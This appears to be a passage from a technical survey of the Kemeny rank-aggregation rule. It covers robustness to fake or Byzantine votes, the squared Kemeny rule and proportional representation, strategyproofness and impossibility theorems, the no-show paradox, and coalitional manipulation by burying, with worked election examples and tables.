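One remedy, called Downward Merge, lets candidates with close head-to-head results share a place. It starts from the Kemeny ranking and merges neighbouring candidates as long as no head-to-head result within a merged group is more lopsided than a chosen threshold.

Two candidates can each be close to a third without being close to each other, so the choice of threshold matters. Suppose the Kemeny ranking is abcd, and c beats d with 51% of the votes, b beats c with 52% and b beats d with 70%. With a threshold of 51%, the method ties c and d. With a threshold of 52%, it first ties b and c, the most lopsided pair that the threshold allows. It can't add d to that tie because b beats d with 70%, so it ranks c above d even though their contest is the closest of all.

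Goibert and colleagues measure how much worse the result fits the votes by the increase in its average distance to them. In their experiments, which had four candidates, the method made the result much harder to change with a negligible increase in distance, both for votes concentrated on near-tied rankings and for randomly generated electorates. It made no difference when nearly all votes were the same or when they were spread almost evenly across the possible rankings. At the highest threshold, all candidates tie, so no attack can change the result, but the result contains no information.

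Part of the measured gain comes from the main measure of damage, which ignores attacks that only break a tie. If c and d are tied in the honest result and a few fake votes put d ahead, the measure records no change. That is reasonable for a website that can show two products side by side. But a committee filling a single post has to break the tie, and the fake votes may decide who gets the job.

### Voters who may be faulty

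Computer scientists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which no trusted authority counts the votes. In *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018) consider a network of n computers that each hold a ranking and must agree on a common one. Up to t unidentified computers are Byzantine, meaning that they may fail or send false information in any way. The aim is to agree on a ranking whose total distance from the honest votes is close to the minimum.

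Some damage is unavoidable. Suppose twelve computers agree on everything except the order of x and y, where they split six to six, and three of the twelve are Byzantine. The honest votes favour x by six to three if all three Byzantine computers voted for y, and favour y by the same margin if all three voted for x. The votes are the same in both cases, so any fixed method sometimes contradicts six honest votes when it could have contradicted three. In general, with n computers of which t are Byzantine, the total number of disagreements with honest votes can be n/(n − 2t) times the minimum. This ratio is 1.25 when a tenth of the computers are Byzantine and close to 3 when nearly a third are.

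The Kemeny ranking of all the votes never does worse than this. Substituting the earlier limit on d into D(s) ≤ D(r) + t × d gives D(s) ≤ D(r) × (h + t)/(h − t). The factor is the same as before because n = h + t. It matters little when the honest votes are close together, because three times a small total is still small, and the total is zero when the honest votes are identical.

Melnyk and colleagues give a procedure that achieves this factor without a central office if fewer than a third of the computers are Byzantine. Each computer sends its vote to all the others and computes a Kemeny ranking from the votes it receives. These rankings can differ because Byzantine computers may send different votes to different recipients. In each of the next t + 1 rounds, a different leader proposes a ranking, and the computers accept it if it respects the pairs on which nearly all of them already agree.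 At least one leader is honest, and once an honest leader has proposed a ranking, all honest computers hold the same ranking and keep it. The result also respects every pair on which the honest votes were unanimous.

### Minorities that the Kemeny rule ignores

Ignoring a minority almost entirely is useful only if the minority is wrong or corrupt. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who asks a booking website to sort hotels 60% by price, 30% by review score and 10% by location. With the three rankings as votes carrying those weights, the Kemeny rule returns the ranking by price alone.

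They propose the squared Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total of squared distances to the votes. This is the mean that Kemeny considered as an alternative to the median. Suppose three members of a hiring committee submit abcd and two submit bcda:

| Ranking | Distance to abcd | Distance to bcda | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
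| bacd | 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| bcad | 2 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| bcda | 3 | 0 | 9 | 27 |

All rankings other than abcd and bacd have larger totals of both kinds than bacd. The Kemeny rule picks abcd, which puts the two members' last choice first. The squared rule picks bacd. Under squaring, a voter's third disagreement adds five times as much to the total as the first, so the total falls when each of the three members gets one more disagreement and each of the other two gets one fewer.

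The two rankings disagree on three pairs. The consensus ranking agrees with the larger group, which has 60% of the votes, on two of those pairs and with the smaller group on the third. This is an example of what Lederer and colleagues call two-rankings proportionality. Whenever the voters submit only two different rankings, the consensus agrees with each on a share of the disputed pairs equal to its share of the votes, rounded to a whole number of pairs. They prove that the squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with neutrality, consistency and a condition that lets a large enough group outweigh any other. The theorem closely mirrors Young and Levenglick's, with proportionality in place of the Condorcet condition.

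The squares are easiest to explain by assuming that the rule adds up a penalty for each vote, based on its distance from the chosen ranking. With one vote v and 2d − 1 copies of a ranking s that disagrees with v on d pairs, v makes up 1/(2d) of the votes, so half of one disputed pair should go its way. Half a pair can round up or down, so s must tie with a neighbouring ranking that is one step closer to v. Moving from s to that neighbour must therefore reduce the penalty for v by as much as it raises the total penalty for the 2d − 1 copies of s, which go from distance 0 to distance 1. If the first step away from a vote adds 1 to its penalty, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, giving totals of 1, 4 and 9.

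### What minorities get in practice

With more than two different rankings, the guarantees are weaker. The Kemeny rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking that 49% of voters share. For the squared rule, Lederer and colleagues prove a limit on the average distance between the result and the rankings of any group with a share α of the votes. This distance is at most √(1/(4α)) times the maximum possible distance, plus a term that becomes negligible for long lists. For long lists, the result can therefore disagree with a group holding 49% of the votes on at most about 71% of all pairs, on average. The formula gives no guarantee for a group with 25% or less. With six candidates, they found by computer that the squared rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking held by about 17% of the voters.

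They also ranked 25 cities, giving 40% of the weight to income per person, 30% to air quality and 30% to sunshine. No criterion had a majority of the weight, but the top five under the Kemeny rule were the five richest cities, in order of income. Two of them, Zurich and Dublin, were among the five least sunny. The squared rule replaced those two with Toronto and Dubai. Dubai is the sunniest of the 25 but has some of the worst air, so a proportional list can still include places that do badly on one criterion.

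In a simulation with ten candidates, 55% of the votes were scattered around one ranking and 45% around its reverse. When both groups were equally scattered, the Kemeny rule returned the larger group's central ranking. When the smaller group was much more united, it returned the smaller group's. This can happen because if only 60% of the larger group support its order of some pair, they make up just 33% of all voters, and a united smaller group joins the rest of the larger group to form a 67% majority for the opposite order. The squared rule chose a ranking between the two groups in both cases. Another experiment looked at the least satisfied group of each size, and groups with less than about 80% of the votes generally did better under the squared rule.

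The squared rule can still ignore small groups entirely. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives an example that corresponds to ten voters:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | abcde |
| 3 | aedcb |
| 3 | bedca |
| 3 | cdeba |

The squared Kemeny ranking is edcba, the reverse of the first vote. That voter is a tenth of the electorate and could expect the result to match their order on one pair in ten, but it matches on none. The ordinary Kemeny rule gives the same ranking, because e beats d, d beats c and so on, all by 6 to 4. The first voter is already so far from the other nine that one more disagreement with that voter adds less to the total than it removes for the others. Lederer proves that the shortfall grows with the number of candidates. With 50 candidates, a ranking whose share of the votes entitles it to ten pairs may get none.

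His alternative, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, fills the ranking from the top. Five candidates form ten pairs, so each of the ten voters starts with a budget of 1. In each round, the next place goes to the candidate with the highest Borda score, with each vote weighted by the voter's remaining budget. The rule then reduces each voter's budget in proportion to how much they contributed to that score. Voters who have had little influence so far therefore keep more of their budget and count for more in later rounds.

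In the example, e comes first, and the first voter pays nothing because e is last on that vote. Then c and d tie for second place, so the rule returns either ecabd, which agrees with the first voter on four pairs, or edacb, which agrees on two. Lederer proves that under this rule, any ranking with a share α of the votes agrees with the result on at least a share α of all pairs, rounded down to a whole pair.

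### Resisting one minority and representing another

A rule that treats all voters alike cannot resist corrupt minorities and also represent honest ones, because the two can submit identical votes. Suppose 21 voters rank ten candidates, so there are 45 pairs. Some submit a ranking r and the others submit its reverse:

| Votes for the reverse | Pairs moved from r, Kemeny | Pairs moved from r, squared Kemeny |
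|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 21 |
| 11 | 45 | 24 |

The squared rule gives the ten voters in the third row 21 pairs, which is fair if they are honest but gives those pairs to the buyer if someone bought their votes. Any rule that satisfies Lederer's condition has the same consequence, since a ranking that agrees with the reverse of r on a share of the pairs must disagree with r on those pairs. Nienkötter and colleagues prove more generally that medians lose their robustness when the distances are squared. In spaces without a maximum distance, one extreme data point can then move the result arbitrarily far. The distance between rankings has a maximum, which limits the damage, and here the corrupt voters get roughly their own share of the pairs.

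The last two rows of the table are exceptions to the usual view that medians are robust and means are not. When honest voters split 11 to 10, changing one vote reverses the entire Kemeny ranking but moves the squared result only three pairs further from r. The Kemeny rule resists corruption when honest voters agree, but the squared rule is steadier when they form two opposed camps of similar size. If twelve votes split evenly between a ranking and its reverse and three of the twelve are corrupt, choosing either camp's ranking may double the honest voters' total distance relative to its minimum. A ranking halfway between the two raises it by half, whichever camp the corrupt votes belong to. When votes are spread evenly over all rankings, one extra vote decides the result under both rules.

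So whether to use the Kemeny rule depends on facts that the votes don't contain. A metasearch engine has good reason to use it if it expects spam and its honest sources mostly agree. A hiring committee that knows all its members has other ways to deal with bribery, and is more likely to worry that 51% of them will decide every place on the list.

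## How one voter can gain by misreporting

Even without a bribe, a committee member may submit a false ranking, because doing so can bring the committee's ranking closer to what that member wants. Whether it does depends on how the member compares possible results. A member whose true ranking is abcd surely prefers the result abdc to dcba, but it is less obvious whether they prefer acdb to bcda.

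### Two ways to compare results

Under a cautious definition, a voter gains from a lie only if it removes some of the disagreements between the result and the voter's true ranking and adds none. For a voter whose true ranking is abc, a change in the result from cab to acb is such a gain. Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, call a rule strategyproof if no lie ever produces such a gain. The Kemeny rule is strategyproof in this sense for any number of candidates, as long as a fixed order of rankings breaks ties.

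Many lies that look profitable are not gains in this sense. *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria* (Athanasoglou, 2014) gives an election with seven voters and six candidates in which one voter's true ranking is bfdeca. The honest Kemeny ranking is cfbdae, which puts this voter's second-to-last choice first and disagrees with the voter on six pairs. If the voter reports afbedc instead, the result becomes fbdaec, which disagrees on only three. The lie removes four disagreements but adds one, because the new result puts a above c, while both the voter's true ranking and the honest Kemeny ranking put c above a. The new result is therefore not between those two rankings, and the lie does not count as a gain.

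Athanasoglou therefore uses the Kendall tau distance, so a voter gains whenever the new result is closer to their true ranking than the old one. Any new result that lies between the old one and the voter's true ranking is also closer, so a rule that passes this test also passes Bossert and Sprumont's. From here on, "strategyproof" alone means strategyproof under the distance definition.

The distance itself has a weakness, because it counts all pairs equally. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, illustrate this with a professor who ranks three job candidates abc. The department's ranking could be bac or acb, each at distance 1 from the professor's. Suppose the department will hire its highest-ranked available candidate. The professor does better with acb if all three candidates or only a and b are available,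 and better with bac only if the choice is between b and c. Without knowing who will be available, the professor has reason to prefer acb, but the distance treats the two rankings as equally good.

### Why betweenness protects the Kemeny rule

Suppose the rule chooses ranking s when the voter is honest, and another ranking t lies between s and the voter's true ranking. The voter agrees with t on every pair where s and t differ, and only those pairs affect the comparison between them. An honest vote therefore gives t as much support against s as any vote could. If s beat t under the honest vote, it still does under a false one. If the two were tied, a false vote either puts s ahead or leaves the tie, and the same tie-break chooses s again.

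So a voter can never obtain their own ranking by misreporting, because that ranking is between itself and every other ranking. Misreporting also can't help a voter whose true ranking is the exact reverse of the result. Every ranking is between a ranking and its reverse, so any change would be a gain of the kind that the rule prevents.

With three candidates, this argument rules out most ways to gain by lying. If a voter's true ranking is abc, the possible results are at distances 0 to 3 from it. The argument excludes every gain that starts at 3 or ends at 0, so a lie can only help by moving the result from distance 2 to distance 1. The argument also excludes a change from cab to acb or from bca to bac. The remaining possibilities are from cab to bac and from bca to acb, and each replaces a ranking with its exact reverse.

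Athanasoglou proved that, with three candidates, a voter can gain by misreporting only if all the duels are tied before or after the misreport. This cannot happen with an odd number of voters, so the Kemeny rule is then strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting. With an even number, it depends on the tie-break. Suppose two voters submit abc and cba, so that all six rankings tie, and the tie-break order starts with cab and then bac. The result is cab. If the first voter reports bac instead, then bac, bca and cba tie, and the result is bac, which is closer to abc. An alphabetical tie-break prevents such gains. Athanasoglou and colleagues worked out exactly which tie-break orders do. There are two shortest ways to turn the first ranking in the order into its exact reverse by swapping adjacent candidates, and each passes through two other rankings. On each route, at least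 one of those two must come before the reverse in the tie-break order.

### Lies that pay with four candidates

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Eberl and Lederer, 2026) gives an example with five voters, who submit abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. Every pairwise comparison is decided 3 to 2. The only Kemeny ranking is dabc, with a total distance of 13. It disagrees with the fourth voter's true ranking, bcda, on four of the six pairs.

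If the fourth voter reports cbda, c beats b instead of losing to it. Candidate b now loses every duel and comes last, while a, c and d form a cycle with equal margins. Three rankings tie:

| Possible result after the lie | Distance from bcda |
|---|---|
| cdab | 3 |
| acdb | 5 |
| dacb | 5 |

Eberl and Lederer take cdab as the new result, so the voter's distance falls from 4 to 3. This requires a tie-break that favours cdab. An alphabetical tie-break would give acdb, and the lie would leave the voter worse off.

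An example from Athanasoglou works under any tie-break. Five voters submit dcba, dacb, bdac, cbda and abcd, and the first of them considers reporting cdba:

| Duel | Honest votes | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | b by 1 | b by 1 |
| a and c | a by 1 | a by 1 |
| a and d | d by 3 | d by 3 |
| b and c | c by 1 | c by 1 |
| b and d | b by 1 | b by 1 |
| c and d | d by 1 | c by 1 |
| Only Kemeny ranking | bdac | cbda |
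| Distance from dcba | 3 | 2 |

With honest votes, every cycle includes the majority for c over b, so the rule overrules that majority, which the first voter agrees with. The first voter's lie reverses the majority between c and d. Every cycle then includes the majority for a over c, so the rule overrules that one instead. The voter loses d above c in the consensus ranking but gains c above b and c above a, both of which match the voter's true preferences.

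Both lies swap only two neighbours. Athanasoglou and colleagues proved that a rule is strategyproof if voters can never obtain exactly their own ranking by lying and never gain by swapping two neighbours on their ballots. The Kemeny rule meets the first condition, so anyone looking for its failures need only check such swaps. These lies are also hard to detect, since the false ballot differs from the true one on a single pair.

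### Other rules have the same problem

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no reasonable rule for electing a single winner from three or more candidates is strategyproof, unless it uses chance. Eberl and Lederer proved two theorems that largely rule out strategyproof rules for producing rankings too, even though a voter who doesn't get their preferred winner can still get their way further down the ranking. Both theorems cover only rules that always return exactly one ranking, so they apply to the Kemeny rule only when it is combined with a tie-break.

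Some rules follow the majorities whenever these form a ranking. According to one theorem, no such rule is strategyproof when there are at least four candidates and at least nine voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters.

The proof starts from nine votes: cdba, badc, dbac, cbad, adcb, cadb, dcba, dabc and abcd. Their majority preferences contain cycles, so the rule could in principle return any ranking. But if any one of the first four voters swaps a and b, the cycles disappear and the rule must return adcb. If the fifth voter instead reports dabc, the rule must return dbac. A strategyproof rule has to give each of these five voters a ranking at least as close to their true one as the result they could force by lying, and only adcb is close enough for all five.

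If the third voter reports dbca instead of dbac, a similar argument shows that the rule must return dcba. The voter's true ranking is at distance 3 from adcb but only 2 from dcba, so the voter gains by misreporting and the rule is not strategyproof. The Kemeny rule returns adcb for the truthful report and dcba for the false one.

Adding pairs of opposite votes extends the proof to larger odd numbers of voters. For even numbers, the proof first doubles the nine votes to 18, so it does not cover some smaller even numbers. A computer search showed that with exactly four candidates, the theorem holds for three or more voters.

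Their main theorem asks for much less than following majorities. A rule needs only to treat all voters alike and respect unanimous preferences. No such rule is strategyproof in either of these cases:

- there are at least five candidates and an even number of voters
- there are four candidates and the number of voters is a multiple of four

Eberl and Lederer found this with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. With two voters and five candidates there are 14,400 possible elections, each with 120 possible results. They wrote the requirements as a formula with 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses, and the solver showed in under a minute that no assignment satisfies it. It did the same for four voters and four candidates.

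The other cases follow from these two. If a suitable rule existed for more than five candidates, we could use it for five by adding extra candidates at the bottom of every vote and deleting them from the result. If one existed for 100 voters, we could use it for two by copying each vote 50 times.

A human-readable version of the proof for two voters and five candidates is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times, so Eberl and Lederer also checked the whole theorem with Isabelle, a proof assistant that verifies every step by computer. Readers only have to trust Isabelle and confirm that the definitions match the intended concepts.

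Some combinations remain outside the theorem. The table shows whether a strategyproof rule exists that treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences:

| Candidates | Voters | Such a rule exists? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | any number | yes, including Kemeny with a suitable tie-break |
| 4 | 2, 3 or 5 | yes |
| 4 | multiples of 4 | no |
| 4 | other numbers above 5 | not settled |
| 5 or more | even numbers | no |
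| 5 or more | odd numbers from 3 up | not settled |

In the last case, Eberl and Lederer proved that no rule works if it also puts x above y whenever all voters but one prefer x to y. In a large electorate, almost any rule a group would want to use meets this condition.

The exceptions are not promising replacements for the Kemeny rule. Athanasoglou and colleagues found the rule for four candidates and two voters by computer. It picks one candidate in advance and ranks that candidate as low as unanimity allows. That candidate comes last in 300 of the 576 possible elections, while each of the other three comes last in 92.

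They also designed strategyproof rules for any number of voters and candidates by giving up equal treatment of voters. These semi-dictator rules copy one voter's ranking, except that the other voters can reverse a few pairs of neighbouring candidates. With ten candidates, the others decide the order of at most three of the 45 pairs.

The Borda rule and ranked pairs treat voters alike and respect unanimous preferences, so the main theorem applies to them as well as to the Kemeny rule. A committee that rejects the Kemeny rule only because a member could gain by lying would have to reject these rules too.

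### How much a lie can gain

A rule might still be acceptable if a voter could never gain much by lying, since lying successfully requires learning how the others will vote and working out what to report. Eberl and Lederer measure the possible gain with the incentive ratio. They count the pairs of candidates on which the result agrees with a voter's true ranking, and divide the count after a lie by the count after an honest vote. The incentive ratio is the largest value of this quotient in any election with a given number of candidates. It equals 1 for a strategyproof rule.

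For the Kemeny rule with m ≥ 4 candidates, the ratio is at least m(m−1)/2 − m and at most m(m−1)/2. The lower bound is 5 for five candidates and 35 for ten.

To prove the lower bound, Eberl and Lederer construct elections in which exactly two rankings tie for the smallest total distance and agree on only m − 1 pairs. With five candidates, these rankings can be abcde and dbeac, which differ on six of the ten pairs. If the tie-break picks abcde and one voter's true ranking is edcab, the result agrees with that voter on only one pair, a above b.

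The tied rankings, abcde and dbeac, differ on six pairs. The voter's true ranking supports dbeac on five of them and abcde only on a above b. By reporting edcba, the voter supports dbeac on all six and breaks the tie in its favor. The result then agrees with the voter's true ranking on five pairs instead of one. With ten candidates, the same method raises this agreement from one pair to 35 out of 45.

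The upper bound follows from betweenness. A voter who agrees with the result on no pair cannot gain by lying. So any voter who does gain agreed with the original result on at least one pair, and can agree with the new result on at most all of them.

Positional scoring rules lack even this protection. Suppose one voter submits abcd and two submit dcba. The Borda rule returns dcba, the reverse of the first voter's ranking. If that voter reports cabd instead, c beats d by 7 points to 6 and the result is cdba, which agrees with the voter's true ranking that c is above d. The number of pairs in agreement rises from zero to one, so the ratio is infinite. Under the Kemeny rule, the first voter could not change the result, because the other two voters are a majority and submit the same ranking.

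An extended version of *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) studies a rule with a much lower ratio, the Minimal Compromise rule. It takes the worst place any voter gives each candidate and ranks first the candidate whose worst place is best.

| Rule | Ratio with 5 candidates | Ratio with 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Compromise | 3 | 8 |
| Kemeny | 5 to 10 | 35 to 45 |
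| Squared Kemeny | 9 to 10 | 44 to 45 |
| Borda and other positional scoring rules | unlimited | unlimited |

The Minimal Compromise rule has a low ratio, but if 99 voters rank a candidate first and one ranks the same candidate last, the rule ranks that candidate last or tied for last. Few committees would accept this to discourage lying.

The ratio is also a worst case. Large gains under the Kemeny rule are possible only when two nearly opposite rankings are tied and a voter recognises the tie. A voter who already agrees with the result on half of the pairs can at most double the number of pairs they agree on. The rule therefore gives no general guarantee against large gains, but the ratio doesn't measure how often a voter in a real election could make one.

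### Voters who care only about the winner

When a committee is filling a single post, its members may care only about who wins, not about the rest of the ranking. A voter can then gain by misreporting under the Kemeny rule even with three candidates. Suppose the votes are abc, bca and cab, and the tie-break picks bca, so the winner is b, the third voter's last choice. If that voter reports acb instead, a beats both rivals and the result is abc. Both results are at distance 2 from the voter's true ranking, cab, so the voter gains nothing by that measure, but the winner is now their second choice.

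Sometimes a voter can do better by not voting at all, which social choice theorists call the no-show paradox. Five voters and six candidates are enough to set it up under the Kemeny rule:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | acdefb |
| 2 | cdefba |
| 2 | bacdef |

Candidate b beats a by 4 to 1, a beats each of c, d, e and f by 3 to 2, and each of those four beats b by 3 to 2. The only Kemeny ranking is acdefb, which overrules the majority for b over a, whose margin is 3. Putting b first would overrule four majorities with a margin of 1 each.

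A sixth voter now joins and honestly reports the ranking abcdef. This vote helps a against b, but it also helps b against the other four candidates, with whom b is now tied. Because b no longer loses to any candidate, the result becomes bacdef. By voting honestly, the sixth voter has changed the winner from a, their first choice, to b, their second.

The ranking as a whole has moved towards this voter, from distance 4 to distance 1. Taking part can never move a Kemeny ranking further from a voter's own. Let r be the result without the voter and s the result with the voter. The others' total distance to s is at least as large as their total distance to r. If s were also further than r from the new voter's ranking, r would have a smaller total than s, so s could not have won. The paradox therefore affects only voters who judge the result by something other than its distance from their own ranking,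 such as who comes first.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner suffers from the paradox when there are at least four candidates and enough voters. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) reports that Moulin's proof needed 25 voters and a later one needed only 12, the smallest number for which the theorem holds. Some rules can fail with fewer voters, as the Kemeny rule does above.

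With three candidates, the Kemeny winner is the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, and with a fixed tie-break this method avoids the paradox. Brandt and colleagues proved that it is essentially the only method that does so while always electing a Condorcet winner. Any such rule must choose its winners from among those this method allows, provided that doubling every vote never changes the rule's result.

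The Borda rule avoids the paradox with any number of candidates. Each vote gives more points to the candidates it ranks higher, so an honest vote cannot help a candidate overtake someone the voter prefers. But the rule does not always elect a Condorcet winner, and by Moulin's theorem no rule can guarantee both that and avoiding the paradox.

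## How groups of voters can change the result

One voter rarely decides a large election, so misreporting their preferences usually helps voters only if many of them do it together. They can coordinate without a formal agreement if a candidate tells supporters how to fill in their ballots, as Bruce Poliquin did in Maine.

### Burying the leader

A group that wants b to beat the leading candidate a can rank a last, below candidates its members like less than a. Social choice theorists call this burying. It worsens a's results in its duels with those candidates, but it cannot improve b's result against a, because the group's members already rank b above a.

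An election with 19 voters and four candidates shows how it works:

| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 2 | abcd |
| 6 | bacd |
| 5 | cabd |
| 6 | dabc |

Candidate a wins every duel, and the Kemeny ranking is abcd. Now suppose the six voters whose true ranking is bacd submit bcda instead:

| Duel | Honest votes | After burying |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a by 7 | a by 7 |
| a and c | a by 9 | c by 3 |
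| a and d | a by 7 | d by 5 |
| b and c | b by 9 | b by 9 |
| b and d | b by 7 | b by 7 |
| c and d | c by 7 | c by 7 |

Candidate a still beats b by 7 but now loses to c and d. The ranking bcda reverses only a's win over b, a margin of 7. Any ranking that starts with a reverses both of a's losses, so its reversed margins total at least 3 + 5 = 8. The total is at least 9 for a ranking that starts with c and at least 14 for one that starts with d. The only Kemeny ranking is therefore bcda, and b wins.

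None of the six could have done this alone. If only five of them bury a, it loses to c by 1 and to d by 3, and these losses are too small to outweigh its win over b.

The six voters gain only if they care mainly about who wins. The result of honest voting, abcd, differs from their true ranking on one pair, and the new result, bcda, differs on two. The new result is therefore worse for them by the distance measure used in the previous section to define a single voter's gain.

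Other voters can respond if they anticipate the plan. If the five voters with cabd move a to the top, a beats c again and wins the election. But if the six voters with dabc retaliate by burying b and submit dacb, c wins every duel, even though c is their last choice and the third choice of the voters who started the burying.

Burying can also fail without any retaliation. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, gives an election in which five voters submit bac, four submit acb and two submit cab. Candidate a wins. If the five bury a by voting bca, c beats a, but c also beats b by 6 to 5, so the five get the candidate they like least. For burying to work, the group's own candidate must be able to beat the candidates the group raises above the leader.

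### A leader whom burying cannot defeat

Durand calls an election manipulable if some group could get a winner they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. Checking every group and every possible set of false ballots would take far too long, so we can instead look at the most damage that burying could do.

Let a be the leader and b the candidate a group wants to elect. The group can include only voters who prefer b to a. If all of them rank a last, a's only votes against a third candidate c come from voters who prefer a to both b and c. If fewer than half the electorate prefer a to both, a loses to c by the largest margin the group can cause.

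Durand calls a candidate a set-safe Condorcet winner if, for every rival b, the candidate's margin over b is larger than the sum of these worst-case losses to the other candidates. In the election with 19 voters, a's margin over b is 7, and the worst-case losses are 3 to c and 5 to d. These losses add up to 8, so a is not a set-safe Condorcet winner.

A candidate who passes this test wins under the Kemeny rule, and no group can change that. Suppose a group could produce a Kemeny ranking with b at the top and a further down. Moving a to the top would make the ranking agree with a's win over b, which the group cannot weaken. The move might also put a above candidates in between who beat a, but a's losses to them add up to less than its win over b. The move would therefore lower the total distance, so the ranking with b at the top could not have been a Kemeny ranking.

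The test is sufficient but not necessary. In the election with eleven voters, a fails the test because it beats b by only 1 and could lose to c by 3. But no group can change the winner, because b loses to both a and c whatever b's supporters do, and c has too few supporters to catch a.

### How much agreement protects a large electorate

How often groups can manipulate an election depends on how much voters agree. If all voters in a large electorate vote at random, groups can almost always change the result under many different rules, so testing rules on completely random votes does little to separate good ones from bad.

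Durand uses a model with one parameter, θ. Each voter has a probability θ of holding the same fixed ranking, and otherwise holds a ranking chosen at random. Williamson and Sargent introduced this model in 1967 to study majority cycles. For any θ above zero, a Condorcet winner almost certainly exists once the electorate is large enough, which matches real votes better than completely random rankings do.

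Suppose θ is 16%, there are four candidates, and the shared ranking is abcd. In a large electorate, about 16% of voters hold that ranking and the other 84% are spread evenly over all 24 rankings. Candidate a beats each rival 58% to 42%, a margin of 16 percentage points.

If the 42% who prefer b to a all vote bcda, the only voters who still rank a above c are those who prefer a to both b and c. These are the 16% with the shared ranking and a third of the random voters, together 44% of the electorate. So c beats a by 12 points, and d does too by the same count. These two losses total 24 points, more than a's 16-point win over b. Candidate b beats c and d comfortably, so the Kemeny ranking is bcda and b wins.

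The general formula comes from the same steps. The leader's margin over b is θ, and the loss to each of the other m − 2 candidates is (1 − 4θ)/3. The leader is safe if

θ > (m − 2) × (1 − 4θ)/3, or equivalently θ > (m − 2)/(4m − 5).

With four candidates, this threshold is 2/11, or about 18%. Durand proves that as the number of voters grows, the probability that the election is manipulable approaches 100% if θ is below the threshold and zero if θ is above it. The probability converges exponentially fast, so the results are relevant for electorates of realistic size. In a small electorate, the change around the threshold is gradual.

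### Why maximin does better

The maximin rule elects the candidate with the highest vote share in their worst duel. In the example with θ at 16%, a's lowest share after the burying is 44%, against c, while b's is 42%, against a, so a still wins. Maximin depends only on each candidate's largest loss, so the formula no longer includes the factor m − 2, and the threshold is 1/7, or about 14%, for any number of candidates.

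The Kemeny rule adds up the losses. With three candidates there is only one loss to count, so the two rules agree. With four or more, several small losses can together outweigh a larger win. For example, if θ is 22% and there are ten candidates, burying makes candidate *a* lose to each of eight others by only 4 points, but these losses total 32 points, which outweighs a win of 22. Clones can change the Kemeny result for the same reason.

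The 19-voter election shows the difference in a small electorate. After the burying, a's lowest score against any rival is 7 votes, against d, and b's is 6, against a. Maximin therefore elects a. So do ranked pairs and the Schulze method, because a's win over b is larger than either of a's losses. No group of voters could change the winner under these three rules. Durand shows that a leader is safe under all of them if, for every two rivals x and y, more voters prefer the leader to both than prefer x to the leader. This election meets that condition because, before the burying, at least 7 voters prefer a to both of any two rivals, and at most 6 prefer any one rival to a.

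The table gives Durand's thresholds for three, four and ten candidates. A lower threshold means that less agreement is enough to protect the result:

| Rule | How it chooses a winner | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin | Elects the candidate whose worst duel is least bad | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) |
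| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from the largest down, skipping any that close a loop | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) |
| Kemeny | Overrules the smallest total margin | 1/7 (14%) | 2/11 (18%) | 8/35 (23%) |
| Plurality | Elects the candidate with the most first places | 1/7 (14%) | 1/5 (20%) | 2/7 (29%) |
| Borda | Elects the candidate with the most evenly spaced points | 1/4 (25%) | 2/5 (40%) | 8/11 (73%) |

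Kemeny's threshold rises with the number of candidates but never exceeds 1/4, and the same limit applies to every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Above 1/4, more than half the voters prefer the leader to both rivals in any pair, so burying cannot make the leader lose a head-to-head contest.

The Borda rule avoids the no-show paradox, but it offers much less protection against groups of voters than the Kemeny rule does. With ten candidates and θ at 70%, about 85% of voters prefer a to b, yet the remaining 15% can make b win by ranking b first and a last. Each such ballot lowers a's score even if it doesn't turn any of a's wins over other candidates into a loss.

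Instant-runoff voting does best, with a threshold of zero. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) explains this result. In the model, for any θ above zero, the leader has more than an equal share of first places in every set of remaining candidates. With four left, the leader has more than a quarter. While b remains in the race, the voters who provide these first places prefer the leader to b, so they have no reason to join b's supporters. The leader therefore cannot have the fewest first places and be eliminated while b remains. However, instant-runoff voting can reject a Condorcet winner, and it can make a candidate lose because some voters moved that candidate up.

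These thresholds describe what groups could do if everyone with a reason to join did so. A rule that is almost always manipulable in this sense may rarely be manipulated in practice. In the four-candidate example with θ at 16%, b's supporters make up 42% of the electorate, and half of them already rank a last. If a random share of b's supporters follow the plan and the rest vote honestly, more than six in seven must follow it for b to win.

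### Elections and film ratings

The model is deliberately crude. Real electorates often have several camps, each with its own ranking, and the remaining voters don't choose rankings at random. Durand therefore tested the model's predictions on two collections of real preferences.

One dataset, gathered by FairVote, an American group that promotes ranked voting, contains ballots from 162 American elections with 3 to 11 candidates each. The other comes from Netflix film ratings and contains 2,243 sets of 3 to 11 films, with the people who rated every film in a set treated as its voters. Candidates whom a voter left unranked, and films that a viewer rated equally, are put in random order.

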